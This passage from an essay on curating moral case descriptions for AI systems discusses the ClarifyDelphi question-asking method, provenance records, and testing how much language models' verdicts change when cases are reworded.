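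A full template can also give a false impression of rigour. Magelssen and colleagues describe committees that use the principles of medical ethics as little more than headings, list whatever seems relevant under them, then announce a conclusion that begins "all in all, we feel that…". With so many values listed, members can pick the ones that support what they already wanted. This is a smaller problem for a curator, who only has to describe the case and can leave the weighing to others, but a curator who knows the verdict can fill in the template just as selectively.

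### Asking for missing facts

A judge can ask about details missing from a description. On the forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva studied, members can answer "INFO" to say they need more information before judging, and the person who posted the dispute can reply. Asking helps with omissions that neither the writer nor the designer of a template foresaw. But the judge has to notice that something is missing, and the models in that study hardly ever asked for more information when they had to choose a label.

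*ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) is an early system that asks questions about moral situations. It had to learn which questions are worth asking. If someone offers a cup of coffee, the time of day hardly matters, but the recipient does, because giving coffee to a colleague is kind and giving it to a toddler is irresponsible.

During training, one model proposes a question and a second model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the usual verdict and one that should weaken it. The researchers then add each answer to the situation and run the Delphi model on both versions. Delphi gives each version a probability of being bad, ok or good. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities, the reward for the question is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

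> reward = ½ Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ/mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ log₂(qₖ/mₖ), where mₖ = (pₖ + qₖ)/2

The reward is 0 if the answer makes no difference to the verdict, and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all. Suppose, with invented figures, that Delphi rates coffee for a toddler as bad with probability 0.9 and ok with 0.1, and coffee for a colleague as good with 0.9 and ok with 0.1. Asking who got the coffee has a reward of 0.9. If the time of day only changes the probability of "good" from 0.9 to 0.8 and of "ok" from 0.1 to 0.2, asking about it has a reward of about 0.01. Training makes the system more likely to ask questions whose answers make a large difference to the verdict.

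Crowd workers rated the questions for 500 situations and found ClarifyDelphi's more relevant and informative than those from simpler systems. These ratings support the method for choosing questions, but they don't show that a judge who gets the answers will reach a better verdict.

The method also depends on Delphi's output to determine which facts are morally relevant. If Delphi wrongly treats a fact as irrelevant, a question about that fact gets no reward. This is a serious weakness because users found Delphi easy to mislead.

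To start the training, Pyatkin and colleagues had collected five questions from people about each of 6,425 situations. More than one person asked exactly the same question in only 10 per cent of the situations. People agreed more than this suggests, because differently worded questions can be about the same fact. For "tipping people decently", three of the five asked in some way about the service, while another asked whether the tipper could afford it. Still, to find the gaps in a case, a curator should probably collect questions from several people instead of relying on one careful reader.

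Questions can also steer the answer. Pyatkin and colleagues told their workers to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, because a question like "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" hints at what would be wrong. For the same reason, it is better to ask Ruth "How have you handled other false claims?" than "Did you let somebody else off?"

Ruth can answer such a question while her case is new, though only from her own side. Years later, there may be nobody to ask about a stored case. The curator can then list the question as unanswered, so that readers don't assume Ruth treated everyone alike just because the text doesn't mention any difference. A verdict can also be conditional. "Ruth was right to report Tom if she reports every false claim" is more useful to a later reader than a plain yes that rests on an unstated assumption.

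### A record of who wrote the case

A provenance record lets readers take account of what the writer knew and wanted. It covers who wrote the text, from what sources, and whether the writer knew the verdict. An invented record for the manager's side of the expense claim might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Writer | A finance officer at the company |
| Sources | Ruth's report and Tom's claim form; no interview with Tom |
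| Verdict known at the time of writing | Yes, the company had already dismissed Tom |
| Later changes | A language model shortened the text; nobody compared it with the original |

The second line gives readers a reason to wonder what Tom would have said. The last line matters in AI repositories because a model can change a fact while appearing to change only the style, as GPT-4 did when it added "clearly" to the mobile-game case.

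Institutions can influence a text too. Magelssen and colleagues describe a hospital whose administration returned a committee's written report and told the committee to reconsider the case with more attention to costs. If the committee had complied and published only the second version, nobody outside the hospital would have known why it emphasized costs.

They also recommend that committees state any contentious moral assumptions. One Norwegian committee considered a patient in a persistent vegetative state, called artificial feeding "futile", and wrote that withdrawing all treatment would be ethically correct. Almost all Norwegian clinicians would probably agree, but many people in other countries would not. Without a note, a model that retrieves the case in another country could treat "futile" as a medical finding.

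Experiments give mixed evidence on whether readers would use such a record. Ghasemi and colleagues found that competition made people more cautious about a speaker's wording. In the other experiment, students who knew they had read one side of a lawsuit still weren't cautious enough. Neither experiment tested how people or language models respond to provenance records. A model's verdict might not reflect the record at all, or the model might give a text too much weight because a professor wrote it.

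The record may therefore be more useful to curators than to readers. With it, a curator can count how many precedents on a topic come from one person, and avoid treating one opinion as several. The curator can also find the texts written after the verdict, which need to be searched for phrases that reveal it, although masking those phrases can't restore missing facts. Magelssen and colleagues suggest that an outsider reread case reports, which would work better if the outsider also had the original sources.

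Confidentiality limits how much a record can contain. Naming the nurse who wrote a case could identify the patient, so the curator may have to give a role or a code instead of a name. The record's reliability also depends on the honesty of the person who fills it in.

### Testing a case by rewriting it

Before admitting a case, a curator can test how much the verdict depends on wording, order or point of view. The curator prepares several versions with the same facts, has a model judge each one in a fresh session, and compares the verdicts. The model must also judge the original several times, to show how much its verdicts vary when the description stays the same.

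Suppose that a curator rewrites 200 cases from a new point of view, once each, and gets the average rates that van Nuenen and Sachdeva reported:

> flips that the noise floor predicts: 200 × 0.083 ≈ 17
>
> flips after the rewrite: 200 × 0.243 ≈ 49
>
> flips left to explain: 49 − 17 = 32

The estimate of 32 unexplained flips is probably too low, because this noise floor overstates how often a single new answer would change by chance. If chance produced only 6 flips, which is near the lowest plausible figure, 43 would remain unexplained.

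The wording may not explain every changed verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even rewrites meant to preserve the content can change who seems to be in control, how prominent someone's intentions are, and how close the people seem to each other. A curator should keep the prompt and labels the same, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not do, and ask someone who knows the case to compare the two texts for lost or added facts.

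The subtraction also doesn't identify which 32 cases have a problem. To find them, the curator could run both versions of all 49 flipped cases ten more times, which takes 980 judgments. If the model blames Ruth in one of ten runs on the original and nine on the rewrite, the rewrite has almost certainly changed the verdict. If it blames her in five runs on the original and six on the rewrite, the verdict is uncertain under either description.

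Using more rewrites catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. If each of five rewrites had an independent 8.3 per cent chance of a random flip, the chance of at least one would be

> 1 − (1 − 0.083)⁵ ≈ 0.35

so a curator who rejected every case that flipped even once would throw out about 70 of the 200 for no good reason. The real number would be lower, because random flips are concentrated in the uncertain cases, but the rule would still be too strict.

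Discarding fragile cases would also leave mostly cases with a clear culprit in the repository, because no-fault verdicts are the most fragile. A model that relied on the repository might become biased toward finding someone at fault. It would be better to keep fragile cases and record how the verdicts were divided under each description.

The choice of judge also matters. Pairs of the four models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested agreed on only 63 to 77 per cent of cases, so a verdict that is stable for one model may not be stable for another. People can react to a rewritten description differently from any of the models.

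A verdict can be stable across rewrites and still be wrong. Suppose a curator rewrites the manager's side of the expense claim twenty times, and a model's verdict is always that Ruth was right to report Tom. The original doesn't mention that she let a colleague correct a similar claim, so none of the rewrites do either. The test shows only that the model gives the same verdict when given the same content. The verdict might change if the missing fact were added, and more rewrites of the same text would not show whether it does.

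The curator has to add a fact to the description to test whether its omission matters. If adding the sentence about the colleague changes the verdict, that fact belongs in the stored case. But the curator first has to learn about the colleague, probably from Tom.

### If no description is neutral

A sceptic could reply that none of this helps, because every account, template and rewrite has an author with moral views. *Biases in bioethics* mentions a similar thought as a possible reason why bioethicists have paid little explicit attention to their biases. Because their field deals with values, it may seem biased by nature, and looking for biases may seem counterproductive.

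Magelssen and colleagues think that nobody can remove bias completely, and that deliberation may be impossible without some prior moral commitments. They still want ethics committees to look for bias, and they believe that doctors who make complex decisions without one are surely more prone to it. They offer no measurements to support that comparison, but their position is coherent, since it may be possible to reduce bias without eliminating it.

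Curators can also find faults in a partisan description without having a neutral one. Comparing Ruth's account with Tom's shows that hers leaves out the colleague and his leaves out the reporting rule. Similarly, if a model blames Ruth after reading "88 per cent accurate" but not after reading "12 per cent false", we know the wording affected the verdict, even if we can't say which wording is neutral.

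The sceptic's stronger objection is that the checks themselves involve moral judgment, because somebody has to decide which rewrites keep the content the same. If one version says that Tom "charged for two dinners he never bought" and another that he "recovered £60 by charging for two dinners", curators will disagree about whether the two describe the same act. This is Anscombe's problem of relevant descriptions, and no number of rewrites can solve it. But the test can show whether the verdict depends on which description is used. If it does, the curator can store both descriptions with their verdicts, and readers can argue about which is relevant.
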